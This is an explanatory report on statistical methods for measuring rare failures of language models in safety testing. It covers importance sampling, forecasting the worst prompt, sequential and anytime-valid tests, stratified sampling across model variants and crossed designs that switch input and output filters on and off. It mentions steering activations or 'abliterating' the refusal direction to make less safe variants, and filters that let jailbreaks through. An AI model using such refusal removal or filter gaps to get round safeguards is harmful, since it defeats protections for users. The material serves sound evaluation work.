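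### Estimating very rare failures

A failure that occurs once in a million responses will probably never appear in testing, but a service that answers a million such requests a day would produce one a day on average. By the rule of three, even showing that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. Evaluators who have access to the model's weights can study rare failures with fewer runs by sampling from a less safe version of it.

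The classic way to do this is importance sampling. The evaluator draws responses from the less safe version, where harmful ones are common, and then corrects for having done so. Each harmful response gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe one. The estimate is

(1/*k*) × the sum of the weights of the harmful responses,

where *k* is the total number of responses, harmless ones included. On average this equals the original model's true failure rate, provided that the less safe version can produce every response the original can.

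Suppose the original model gives a harmful response 0.01% of the time and the less safe version does so 20% of the time, and that every harmful response has the same weight, 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0005. In 500 runs, the less safe version gives about 100 harmful responses, so the estimate of the original model's rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. With 500 runs of the original model, there is about a 95% chance of seeing no harmful responses.

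A few very large weights can dominate the estimate, so Angell, Singhal and colleagues keep the less safe version close to the original. They build it by adding to the model's internal activations a direction that makes refusals less likely. They can also blend its token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to find the settings that give the most stable estimates.

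Estimates made with 10 to 20 times fewer samples matched those from brute-force sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The tests covered only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering.

Logit-path extrapolation, which appeared in May 2026, uses a less safe variant differently. Its developers took Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, which had the internal direction associated with refusal removed. They blended the two models' logits, the raw scores each gives possible next tokens, in varying proportions. Harmful answers were common when the abliterated copy dominated the blend and became rarer as the original's share grew.

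Once the rate of harmful answers fell below 50%, its logarithm declined in roughly a straight line as the original model's share of the blend rose. The method measures the rate at blends where failures are still frequent, then extends the line to the original model. If the failure rate is 10% when the original makes up 60% of the blend and 1% when it makes up 80%, the line predicts 0.1% for the original alone.

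The developers tested whether the method could identify which harmful prompts Qwen 3 4B would answer at least once in 100,000 runs, using only prompts the model had refused 100 times in a row. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it outperformed importance sampling. That reduction applies to sorting prompts into two groups, and may not apply to estimating each prompt's rate accurately.

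A commenter objected that the less safe variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original insults users with one word once in every 100,000 responses and with another once in every million, but the variant uses only the second word. Blending in more of the variant makes the second insult more common and leaves the first as rare as before. The line then predicts about one insult in a million responses, roughly a tenth of the true rate.

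This is a serious objection, because the evaluator can't see the missing kind of failure in the variant's responses. Importance sampling has a similar problem. Its estimate is right on average, but if the variant almost never produces the original's usual failure, most sets of sampled responses will miss it and give an estimate that is too low. An evaluator with two variants made in different ways could compare their estimates. Close agreement would be somewhat reassuring, and a large gap would show that at least one estimate is wrong.

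*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent method that needs only one blend. It uses the token probabilities from a single batch of responses to calculate both the failure rate and the slope of the line at that blend. This saves runs but relies more heavily on the line being straight. The evaluator must assume that the slope holds all the way to the original model, without the additional blends that could show whether the line curves.

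### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

These methods estimate how often a given prompt fails. A developer may also want to know how bad the worst of the many prompts that users send will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from a much smaller set of prompts.

One method estimates a failure rate *p* for each test prompt and converts it to a score, −log(−log *p*). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to estimate the share of prompts above even higher scores.

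Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically fails 0.1% of the time and the worst in 1,000 fails 1% of the time. This tenfold increase in prompts reduces −log *p*, where *p* is the worst prompt's failure rate, by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst prompt in 10,000 would fail about 5% of the time and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. In their tests on requests for dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A developer could use a forecast that precise to judge whether to expect a serious problem, but not to compare two similar models. Across all the sizes they tried, their forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

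Jones and colleagues forecast the failure rate of the worst prompt, the share of prompts with a failure rate above some threshold, and the chance of at least one failure if every prompt runs once. That chance can be high even when each prompt rarely fails. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which Jones and colleagues could calculate without sampling. In a smaller test with sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, their forecasts of whether the worst prompt's failure rate would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it can't account for an attacker who changes approach after each refusal.

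Because the forecast relies on the ten highest scores, selection bias tends to make it too high if the evaluator has run each prompt only a few times. Fresh runs of the top prompts would correct this.

### Dividing 3,000 runs

Suppose the evaluator can afford 3,000 runs on the flagship. They could run 3,000 prompts once, 300 prompts ten times or 30 prompts a hundred times. For *m* randomly chosen prompts with *k* runs each, the variance of the average failure rate is

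*σ*²/*m* + *v*/(*mk*),

where *σ*² is the variance of the true failure rates across prompts and *v* is the average variance of a single run around its own prompt's rate. All three plans have the same total, *mk*, so only the first term differs. As with siblings, spreading the runs more widely gives a more precise average, so one run on each of 3,000 prompts is the best plan for estimating it.

The table compares the plans for a set of prompts whose failure rates average 10% and follow a beta distribution with *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 3.6. Under this distribution, many prompts rarely fail and a few fail often.

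| Plan | 95% margin for the average rate | Prompts expected to fail at least once | Chance of seeing a 1% prompt fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 prompts, once each | ±1.1 points | 300 | 1% |
| 300 prompts, 10 times each | ±1.8 points | 128 | 10% |
| 30 prompts, 100 times each | ±4.9 points | 22 | 63% |

The first plan also finds the most failing prompts, which is useful if the developer wants varied examples to study. But it doesn't show how failures are distributed across prompts. Its 300 failures could come from 300 prompts that always fail or from 3,000 that each fail 10% of the time.

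Running 300 prompts ten times each is better for predicting what happens when attackers retry. Feng and colleagues calculated that, with 10,000 attempts and with *α* at 0.4 and *β* at 4, the estimate of *α* is most precise with about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. In their experiments, ten attempts on each of 80 requests gave an average error of 2.98 points. With about the same total number of attempts, five on each of 159 requests gave an error of 3.42, and 20 on each of 40 gave 3.46. These differences are small, so the evaluator doesn't need to use exactly ten.

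*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in tests of AI judges. More test items reduce the error from differences between items, repeated calls reduce one part of the random noise, and another part depends only on the total number of calls. The best number of items is therefore higher when the items differ more.

Running 30 prompts a hundred times each suits questions about those particular prompts, such as whether a sensitive request is safe against someone who retries it many times, or which of two jailbreaks gains more from repetition. The results are a poor guide to the wider set of prompts. If 75% of the 30 prompts produce a failure within 100 runs, the estimate for the wider set has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way.

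Small changes in wording are another reason to favour more prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewrite, so running the original a hundred times without getting a harmful answer would not have revealed the risk.

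For the evaluator in the example, 300 prompts run ten times each is a sensible default, because it gives a fairly precise average and some idea of how failures are distributed. They should also run the tester's original prompt at least 100 times and report that result separately. If the evaluator has only the 264 prompts from the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, running each about 11 times would use nearly the whole budget and give a quite precise average, but only for those prompts.

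## How should the sample grow when failures appear?

A plan of 300 prompts run ten times each fixes the sample size in advance, but the evaluator sees the results as they arrive. The evaluator may want to stop and report a problem after a few early failures, or move on to another variant after a run of passes. Either choice can be reasonable if it follows a suitable rule chosen before testing starts.

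### Why stopping at a convenient moment causes false alarms

Suppose a variant fails 1% of the time, which the evaluator considers acceptable. The evaluator plans 300 runs and will report the variant if it fails seven times or more. The chance of that happening is only 3.3%.

Now suppose the evaluator instead checks after every run, and reports the variant as soon as the chance of seeing at least that many failures would be 5% or less at a 1% failure rate. One failure in the first five runs is enough, since its chance is 4.9%. So are two failures in the first 35 runs, three in the first 82, or four in the first 137. Each of these is unlikely at a 1% failure rate, but the chance of at least one false alarm over 300 runs is about 16%.

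Statisticians call this problem optional stopping. In *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, Hait (2026) found a similar effect in simulated comparisons between two equally good systems. A single planned check would wrongly declare the first system better 2.5% of the time, but checking after every batch and stopping at the first favourable result did so 16.38% of the time.

Switching to Bayesian statistics doesn't automatically solve this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) reviews work showing that stopping rules can distort Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, unless specific conditions hold. Some researchers believe that stopping rules can never distort them.

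Stopping early is always safe once the remaining runs can't change the decision. For example, if the seventh failure arrives on run 120 of the planned 300, the remaining 180 runs can't bring the count back below seven.

### How industry enlarges a sample

Manufacturers have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests some items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch. Inspectors usually start from an acceptable quality level, which US vehicle rules reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller define as the highest percentage of failing vehicles that is satisfactory as a process average. Each sampling plan has a pass number and a fail number.

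In double sampling, the inspector takes a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. Suppose an inspector tests 80 items, accepts the lot if none fails and rejects it if three or more fail. After one or two failures, the inspector tests another 80 and accepts the lot if the two samples contain at most three failures in total. This plan accepts 91% of lots with a 1% failure rate and 4.5% of lots with a 5% failure rate. The inspector needs the second sample for about half of the lots with the 1% failure rate and a fifth of those with the 5% rate. The acceptance percentages already account for both stages, so the extra sample doesn't cause the problem described above.

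The 1999 edition of ISO 2859-1, the international standard for this kind of inspection, also has rules for responding to failures across lots. If an inspector rejects two lots within five consecutive lots, inspection becomes "tightened", which usually keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer failures. Inspection returns to normal after five accepted lots in a row. If the inspector rejects five lots during tightened inspection, acceptance stops until the supplier improves its process.

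An evaluator could treat a developer's successive releases as lots. If two of five releases failed, the evaluator would test the next one more strictly, even if it performed well in early runs. The rule is less suitable for the 40 variants in the example, because they have no natural order and the evaluator wants to know about all of them at once.

Vehicle emissions testing is a closer parallel. EU testers group vehicles with similar engines and emission controls into families. Under the Euro 6 rules for cars, they start with three vehicles from a family and can add more, up to ten, until the number of failures is low enough to pass the family or high enough to fail it.

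The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/35* (2025), which covers lorries and other heavy vehicles, also selects vehicles for testing by family. When a family fails a carbon dioxide emissions check, authorities should investigate whether a specific component is the cause. If so, "more vehicles could be concerned", according to the text reproduced by Lexaris, so the investigation can extend beyond the family that failed.

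Who decides to enlarge the sample also matters. In one US audit procedure, described in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations), the manufacturer may add engines or vehicles in multiples of four, up to a total of 20. It can do this repeatedly, and each new result replaces the last, so it has an incentive to continue after a bad result and stop after a good one. An AI developer that could extend its own tests this way would have the same incentive, so the rule should state when the extra runs happen.

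### Wald's test: deciding after every run

Abraham Wald, a statistician, developed a test in the 1940s that allows a decision after every observation. The evaluator chooses an acceptable failure rate, *p*₀, and an unacceptable one, *p*₁. After *k* failures and *s* passes, the likelihood ratio shows how much better the unacceptable rate explains the results:

(*p*₁/*p*₀)^*k* × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))^*s*.

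The evaluator rejects the variant if the ratio rises to an upper threshold *A*, accepts it if the ratio falls to a lower threshold *B*, and otherwise continues testing.

The thresholds depend on the error rates the evaluator will tolerate. Let *α* be the chance of rejecting an acceptable variant and *β* the chance of accepting an unacceptable one. Every sequence of results that leads to rejection is at least *A* times as likely under *p*₁ as under *p*₀. Adding up all such sequences gives 1 − *β* ≥ *Aα*, so *A* can be at most (1 − *β*)/*α*. The same reasoning for acceptance gives *β* ≤ *B*(1 − *α*). Wald set

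*A* = (1 − *β*)/*α* and *B* = *β*/(1 − *α*).

These are slightly approximate, because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it.

Suppose the acceptable rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 5%, and both error rates are 5%. Then *A* is 19 and *B* is 1/19. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 5, and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The number of passes needed for acceptance is therefore

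(log 19 + *k* log 5) / log(0.99/0.95) ≈ 71.4 + 39.0*k*.

With no failures, the evaluator accepts the variant after 72 passes. Each failure adds about 39 passes to the requirement.

| Failures so far | Total passes needed to accept | Reject if this failure arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 111 | Never |
| 2 | 150 | Within the first 8 runs |
| 3 | 189 | Within the first 48 runs |
| 4 | 228 | Within the first 88 runs |
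| 5 | 267 | Within the first 128 runs |

As calculated earlier, 59 clean runs are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate at 95% confidence. Wald's test requires 72 because it can also accept a variant after a failure. A variant that fails 5% of the time has a 2.5% chance of passing 72 times in a row, a 1.2% chance of being accepted after one failure, and a 0.6% chance after two. Including acceptance after three or more failures, its total chance of being accepted is about 5%.

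A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 181 runs. Wald's test takes about 110 on average if the true rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%. It takes longest when the true rate is near 2.5%, because the evidence from failures and passes roughly cancels out. The evaluator should therefore set a maximum, such as 300 runs, and report the variant as undecided if the test reaches it without a result.

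*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) proposes three similar verdicts for a single prompt. The method runs the prompt repeatedly until the results show that its rate of invalid answers is within or over a chosen limit, or until the budget runs out. Prompts whose true rate is close to the limit take the most runs.

### Betting against a claim

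Wald's test requires the evaluator to choose one unacceptable rate and keep to it. A more flexible approach treats testing as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that a variant fails at most 1% of the time. After *n* runs, the gambler's wealth is

*W*ₙ = (1 + *λ*₁(*X*₁ − 0.01)) × … × (1 + *λ*ₙ(*X*ₙ − 0.01)),

where *X*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it passes. The bet *λ*ᵢ can be anything from 0 to 100, but the gambler has to choose it before seeing the result. Within that range the gambler can never go into debt.

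If the claim is true, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected wealth never rises above one. This holds even if the gambler plans to quit on reaching 20. The expected wealth is then at least 20 times the chance of reaching 20, so that chance is at most 1/20, or 5%. More generally, the chance of ever reaching 1/*α* is at most *α*, a result known as Ville's inequality.

The evaluator can therefore check after every run and reject the claim if the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. The guarantee holds no matter when or why the evaluator stops, whether because of a deadline, a promising result or a lack of money.

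With *λ* = 4.04, each failure multiplies the wealth by 5 and each pass multiplies it by about 0.96, the same factors as in Wald's test. If a variant fails three times in its first 40 runs, the wealth is 5³ × 0.9596^37, or about 27, and the evaluator can report that the variant's failure rate is above 1%. To clear a variant, the evaluator bets against the claim that its failure rate is at least 5%. This inverts both factors, and 73 passes without a failure are enough.

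The gambler can also change the bet or choose the next prompt based on earlier results. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this freedom to test whether a system has any failure modes, under arbitrary rules for sampling and stopping. For example, an evaluator could bet against the claim that no prompt on a list fails more than 1% of the time, and concentrate on the prompts that seem most likely to fail. Reaching 20 would be good evidence that at least one prompt fails more than 1% of the time, but not that the average failure rate on the list is above 1%.

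Anytime-valid methods differ greatly in how many runs they need. Mohandas uses a general bound that holds for any measurement between 0 and 1 and doesn't take advantage of the low variance of rare failures. At 95% confidence, this bound needs about 32,000 runs without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%. A betting-based test that stakes all its wealth on each run passing needs only 299, but a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero and end the test. A test that makes smaller bets can continue after a failure and still need far fewer runs than the general bound.

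### What it costs to stop at any time

Anytime-valid tests can be less likely than fixed-sample tests to detect a real problem. Holmes and Walker (2026) measured this in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, using a standard problem with a maximum of about 500 observations. The fixed-sample test detected a particular effect 90% of the time, while a typical anytime-valid test based on likelihood ratios detected it 44% of the time.

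Their alternative keeps the fixed test and predicts its result. After each observation, they calculate the chance that the full sample would still lead to rejecting the claim being tested, assuming the claim is true. If that chance is high enough, they stop and reject the claim. They choose the threshold by simulation to keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%.

When the claim was false, the method typically saved 20% to 25% of the observations. It reduced the chance of detecting the effect by about half a percentage point, but raising the maximum sample size by about 2% could make up for this. In data from a large stroke trial, the method reached the same conclusion after 7 of 15 months as the final analysis did.

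The saving may be smaller for rare failures. For example, the fixed test rejects a 1% failure rate after seven failures in 300 runs. If the true rate is 1%, a variant that has failed six times in its first 20 runs has a 94% chance of failing at least once more in the other 280. With a threshold of 95%, the evaluator would have to wait for the seventh failure, when any fixed test could stop anyway. The method also needs a maximum sample size, whereas a betting test can continue for as long as the budget allows.

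Evaluators can reduce their work more when they compare two related models and people grade the answers. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tests whether an updated model is worse than the old one by more than a set tolerance. If both versions give the same answer, grading it can't reveal a difference, so people grade only the disagreements. The predicted number of labels is roughly proportional to the share of cases where the versions disagree. In the example, the evaluator could use this method to check whether a quantised copy is worse than the flagship.

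*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) also uses an AI judge to choose which answers people should grade. Its method, SOLD, scores a prompt as 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. It runs four betting tests to decide whether the new version is better, worse or about the same. At most two of the four claims being tested can lead to a wrong decision, so each test must reach a wealth of 40 instead of 20 to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

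SOLD was tested on four pairs of language models that had answered thousands of multiple-choice questions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. On average, choosing questions at random without a judge took 5.41 times as many labels as SOLD, and the method from *Pay Only for Disagreement* took 6.65 times as many. No method made a wrong decision in 9,600 trials. These tests measured accuracy, and jailbreak judges may be less reliable. In simulations with a badly overconfident judge, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels unless it corrected the judge's probabilities along the way.

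### Enlarging one stratum or the whole sample

An evaluator who finds a failure in one variant can run more prompts on it, test more variants like it or test more of the whole family. Suppose 4 of the 40 variants are the developer's, 6 are merges and 30 are others. The evaluator has tested all 4 of the developer's variants, 2 of the merges and 6 of the others, and has found a failure in only one, a merge.

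The evaluator should test the other merges first, because only four remain and testing them replaces an estimate from two merges with a count of all six. Variants that aren't merges may also have the flaw. Six of those 30 variants were tested and all were clean, but at 95% confidence that is consistent with as many as 10 of the 30 being affected. Testing another six at random would reduce that number to 5 if they were also clean.

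The reason for enlarging the whole sample would be evidence of a shared cause. As with the lorry component, that cause may not follow the boundaries between strata. If the affected merge and two fine-tuned models used the same training data, the evaluator should test every variant that used it. One reasonable set of rules is:

| Result | Variants to add |
|---|---|
| One variant fails | The rest of its stratum if small, or a second random draw if large |
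| Variants in two strata fail | A second random draw from every stratum |
| The failing variants share a component | Every variant with that component |
| The base model fails | The whole family, starting with the most used variants |

The evaluator should still make a small random draw from strata without failures. Otherwise, the sample grows only where the evaluator already suspects a problem, and the clean strata look safer than the evidence supports. Any estimate for the whole family has to weight each stratum by its size.

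### Dividing the runs between strata

Suppose the evaluator has 1,200 runs to estimate the family's average failure rate. Equal allocation gives each stratum 400. Proportional allocation gives each variant 30, so larger strata get more. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, makes the estimate as precise as possible by giving stratum *j* a share of the runs proportional to

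*N*ⱼ × √(*p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)),

where *N*ⱼ is the number of variants in the stratum and *p*ⱼ is its failure rate. It puts more runs where the results vary more.

If every variant within a stratum has the same failure rate, and the rates are 2% for the developer's variants, 10% for the 30 others and 40% for the merges, the allocations are:

| Allocation | Developer's 4 | Other 30 | 6 merges | 95% margin for the family average |
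|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 400 | 400 | 400 | ±2.3 points |
| Proportional | 120 | 900 | 180 | ±1.8 points |
| Neyman | 54 | 864 | 282 | ±1.8 points |

Neyman allocation is barely more precise than proportional allocation here, and it assigns about 13 runs to each of the developer's variants, which probably have the most users. Equal allocation gives a worse estimate of the average but assigns 100 runs to each of those variants, so an evaluator who mainly wants to protect users should prefer it.

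Neyman allocation also requires the failure rates, which the evaluator doesn't know in advance. Estimating them from early results can miss rare failures. If a stratum has no failures in its first few runs, its estimated variation is zero, so the formula gives it no more runs. Hait's adaptive rule avoids this by always reserving some runs for every stratum.

Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate, may also be a poor choice for a test that stops early. Hait replayed results from two models on questions in 57 subjects, requiring a separate guarantee for each subject. When he weighted subjects by their number of questions, Neyman allocation took a median of 32,585 comparisons to identify the better model, compared with 33,085 for equal allocation and 25,485 for proportional allocation.

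Zhou and colleagues found a more serious problem when they used Neyman allocation to choose individual prompts. It rarely selects prompts on which the AI judge is confident. If the judge is wrong about one of these, that prompt's result gets a very large weight, so the gambler has to keep every bet small to avoid going into debt. In simulations, Neyman allocation needed on average 6.49 times as many labels as SOLD. In the hardest case, the number of labels it needed rose from 1,426 to 2,743 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%.

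An evaluator can also choose which prompt to run next to reduce uncertainty about each one. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method for doing this and tests it with GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. One aim is to count the prompts that the model refuses more than 95% of the time. The method suits an evaluator who wants a verdict on each prompt, since repeating prompts whose results are already clear would waste runs.

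### Sharing the error rate across 40 variants

If the evaluator tests 40 acceptable variants separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is two. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^40, or 87%.

The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 40. Each variant then has a false alarm rate of 0.125%, and its betting test must reach a wealth of 800 instead of 20. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the variants' results are correlated.

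The correction raises the number of runs by much less than it raises the threshold, because wealth multiplies. For a variant that fails 5% of the time, reaching a wealth of 800 takes roughly 160 runs on average, and reaching 20 takes roughly 70, ignoring any overshoot. The evaluator can also divide the 5% false-alarm allowance unequally. If half goes to the developer's 4 variants and half to the other 36, the wealth thresholds become 160 and 1,440, and the evaluator can detect problems in the most used variants sooner.

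When many variants have the flaw, the evaluator may accept a few false alarms to find more of the flawed variants. The e-Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the variants reported. With 40 variants and a limit of 5%, the evaluator finds the largest *k* for which the *k* variants with the most wealth each have at least 800/*k*, and reports those variants. If eight variants each have a wealth of at least 100, the evaluator can report all eight, even if none has reached 800. Zhou and colleagues point out that this procedure works however the tests depend on one another, and that a related procedure, e-LOND, handles model updates that arrive one after another.

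An evaluator who clears the family only if all 40 variants pass doesn't need to divide the error rate among them. Suppose each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an unacceptable variant. If any variant is unacceptable, the family can pass only if that variant does, so the chance of wrongly clearing the family is at most 5%. But a good family can fail under this rule. The Wald test above rejects a variant with a 1% failure rate about 3% of the time, so if the results were independent, 40 such variants would all pass only about 31% of the time.

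An evaluator who needs only the family average can draw a random variant and a random prompt for each run and put all the results into one test, instead of reaching a separate verdict on each variant. In Hait's replay, a pooled test like this took a median of 305 comparisons to identify the better model overall, while the best method with separate guarantees for all 57 subjects took 30,385. Hait warns that this comparison exaggerates the benefit of pooling, because sharper stratified methods exist for testing a single average. An intermediate option is to test several weightings of the subjects. When Hait checked results more often and tested in one direction only, showing that one model was better took a median of 205 comparisons under one weighting and 285 under three.

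A pooled test can hide a dangerous variant. If one of the 40 variants always fails and the rest never do, the family's average failure rate is only 2.5%. The evaluator in the example should therefore test the developer's 4 variants separately. The evaluator could pool the other 36, then split the pool if failures appear.

### Where language models break the assumptions

Wald's test assumes that runs are independent, but repeated runs of the same few prompts are correlated. The evaluator can largely avoid this by drawing a new prompt at random from the list for every run. The results are then independent observations of the list's average failure rate, even if the prompts' individual failure rates differ widely. Cached responses would still break independence. Hait notes that the mathematics for testing correlated groups has to be developed separately.

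The failure rate must also stay fixed for the verdict to apply to the model users have now. If the host updates the model after 60 passes, 12 more passes on the new version don't complete the required 72. The evaluator should restart the count after any known change. A betting test against the claim that the rate never exceeds 1% is still valid when the rate varies, but reaching the threshold may show only that the rate exceeded 1% at some point.

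Grading errors can be even more damaging. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, as in the earlier example. A variant that never fails would appear to fail 2% of the time, and the Wald test above would reject it about 26% of the time. If a variant's true failure rate were 1%, the test would reject it more than 60% of the time, compared with 3% without grading errors. More runs make this worse because they make the measured failure rate more precise without removing the judge's errors. The evaluator could have a person check every flagged answer before counting it, or raise both rates in the test to allow for false alarms.

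A judge may also count an answer as harmful when its instructions wouldn't work. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that breaks an answer into steps and checks them against outside sources. On answers designed to test for this mistake, the method cut the false positive rate by 14.9 percentage points, and it reclassified many apparent jailbreaks as invalid. Without such a check, an evaluator who extends the sample after every apparent failure could use many of the added tests to follow up harmless answers.

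### Rules from AI evaluators

In FAR.AI's published three-stage screen, described earlier, only attacks that succeed often enough against a model are tested on more requests. The rule doesn't cover which related models to test next, and FAR.AI designed it to find universal jailbreaks, not to control the rate of false alarms across a family.

The anytime-valid methods above are academic proposals. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* cites Anthropic and others for a common recommendation to assemble 10 to 50 varied test cases. That is a guide to the size of an initial test suite, with no rule for enlarging it after a failure. Developers and government institutes may have internal rules, but AI testing appears to have no widely used counterpart to ISO 2859-1.

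## What if the same model behaves differently from one deployment to another?

Runs on the flagship may not all test the same thing, because three hosts serve it, each with its own filters and settings, and any of them may change something without telling its customers. If the flagship fails 2% of the time on one host and 30% on another, the evaluator needs to know whether the cause is the model or the host's setup.

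Hosts declare some differences between deployments, so the evaluator knows about them before testing. A host may publish its system prompt, describe its filters, or let customers choose the temperature and whether the model can search the internet. Other differences are hidden. A host might update the model without announcing it, route some requests to a cheaper model, show a trial version to some accounts, serve a quantised copy under the original name, or have a fault on some of its machines. The evaluator can sample each declared configuration separately, but has to detect hidden differences before doing the same for them.

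### Treating declared differences as strata

Each combination of host, system prompt, filters and settings that many users get can be a stratum. Suppose the three hosts handle 70%, 20% and 10% of requests to the flagship, and their failure rates are 2%, 5% and 30%. The traffic-weighted average is 5.4%. The unweighted average is 12.3%, which isn't the failure rate for any real group of users. The evaluator should also report the three rates separately, because the third host's customers face a much higher risk than either average.

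A setting that the customer requests may not take effect. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined 37 endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) that offered one of two open-weight models through OpenRouter. Six appeared to ignore the requested temperature. An evaluator can check for this by sending a few prompts repeatedly at temperatures of 0 and 1. If the answers vary as much at 0 as at 1, the host is probably using its own temperature.

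### Switching safeguards on and off

A crossed design runs the same prompts under every combination of safeguards. Suppose a deployment has an input filter, which screens requests, and an output filter, which screens replies. The table gives invented results for 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Input filter | Output filter | Harmful answers that reach the user |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 120 (60%) |
| On | Off | 60 (30%) |
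| Off | On | 60 (30%) |
| On | On | 50 (25%) |

With both filters off, the results reflect the model alone. It gives harmful answers to 120 of the prompts (60%), so its training to refuse is weak against this jailbreak. With both filters on, 50 of those answers still get through, so the filters have a gap as well. If the model had answered only 3% of the prompts with the filters off, we would have learned little about the filters, because they would have had almost nothing to stop.

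Changing one safeguard at a time would be misleading here. With both filters on, the failure rate is 25%, and switching off either one raises it only to 30%. A developer might decide that it could do without both, but removing both would raise the rate to 60%. Starting with both filters off would instead overstate their combined effect. Either filter alone halves the rate to 30%, which suggests that the two together would reduce it to 15%. They reduce it only to 25% because they mostly catch the same prompts.

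Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on another. Its size here is the output filter's effect with the input filter on, minus its effect with the input filter off:

(25 − 30) − (30 − 60) = 25 percentage points.

If the four sets of runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 12 to 38 points. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of a filter's average effect, so measuring the interaction as precisely takes four times as many runs.

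The evaluator can often save runs by reusing replies. If the filters only read and block text, the evaluator can collect one reply to each prompt with both filters off, then run the input filter on the prompts and the output filter on the saved replies. This fills in all four rows with 200 model runs instead of 800. It also removes a source of noise, since a prompt can no longer succeed in one row and fail in another just because the model worded its reply differently. The shortcut doesn't work if a filter changes how the model responds, or if the attacker can try again after a block.

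The prompts should include the harmful requests without the jailbreak, as well as harmless requests in the jailbreak's format. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts than to plain ones. One explanation they suggest is that a model may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak. Such a safeguard could produce good results on jailbreak prompts while failing to stop plain harmful requests and blocking harmless ones that look like jailbreaks.

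System prompts, tools and internet access can go into the same design, but the number of combinations doubles with each on-or-off factor added, reaching 32 with five. If interactions among three or more factors are negligible, the evaluator can run only the 16 combinations in which an odd number of factors are on and still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair. The 16 include the combination with everything on, which may be the one that users get. A covering array would need fewer combinations, but it can only reveal that a failure exists, not how much each factor contributes.

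Outsiders usually can't switch off a host's filters, but they can run an open-weight model without any, or compare deployments such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Comparing two finished products is less informative than a crossed design, because several safeguards may differ at once. Maple and colleagues expect models with added guardrails to resist jailbreaks better than bare models, and to do better still when the underlying model is more resistant. That seems likely, but they didn't test any model both with and without guardrails.

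### Faults that affect only some requests

The best-documented hidden differences between deployments come from a developer's own servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and initially affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the rate, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The rate also varied by platform, reaching at most 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

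The second fault corrupted the output on some of Anthropic's own servers, so that a reply in English might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third came from a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, and sometimes excluded the most likely next token from consideration. Whether this happened depended on details such as how many requests the chip was processing together and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

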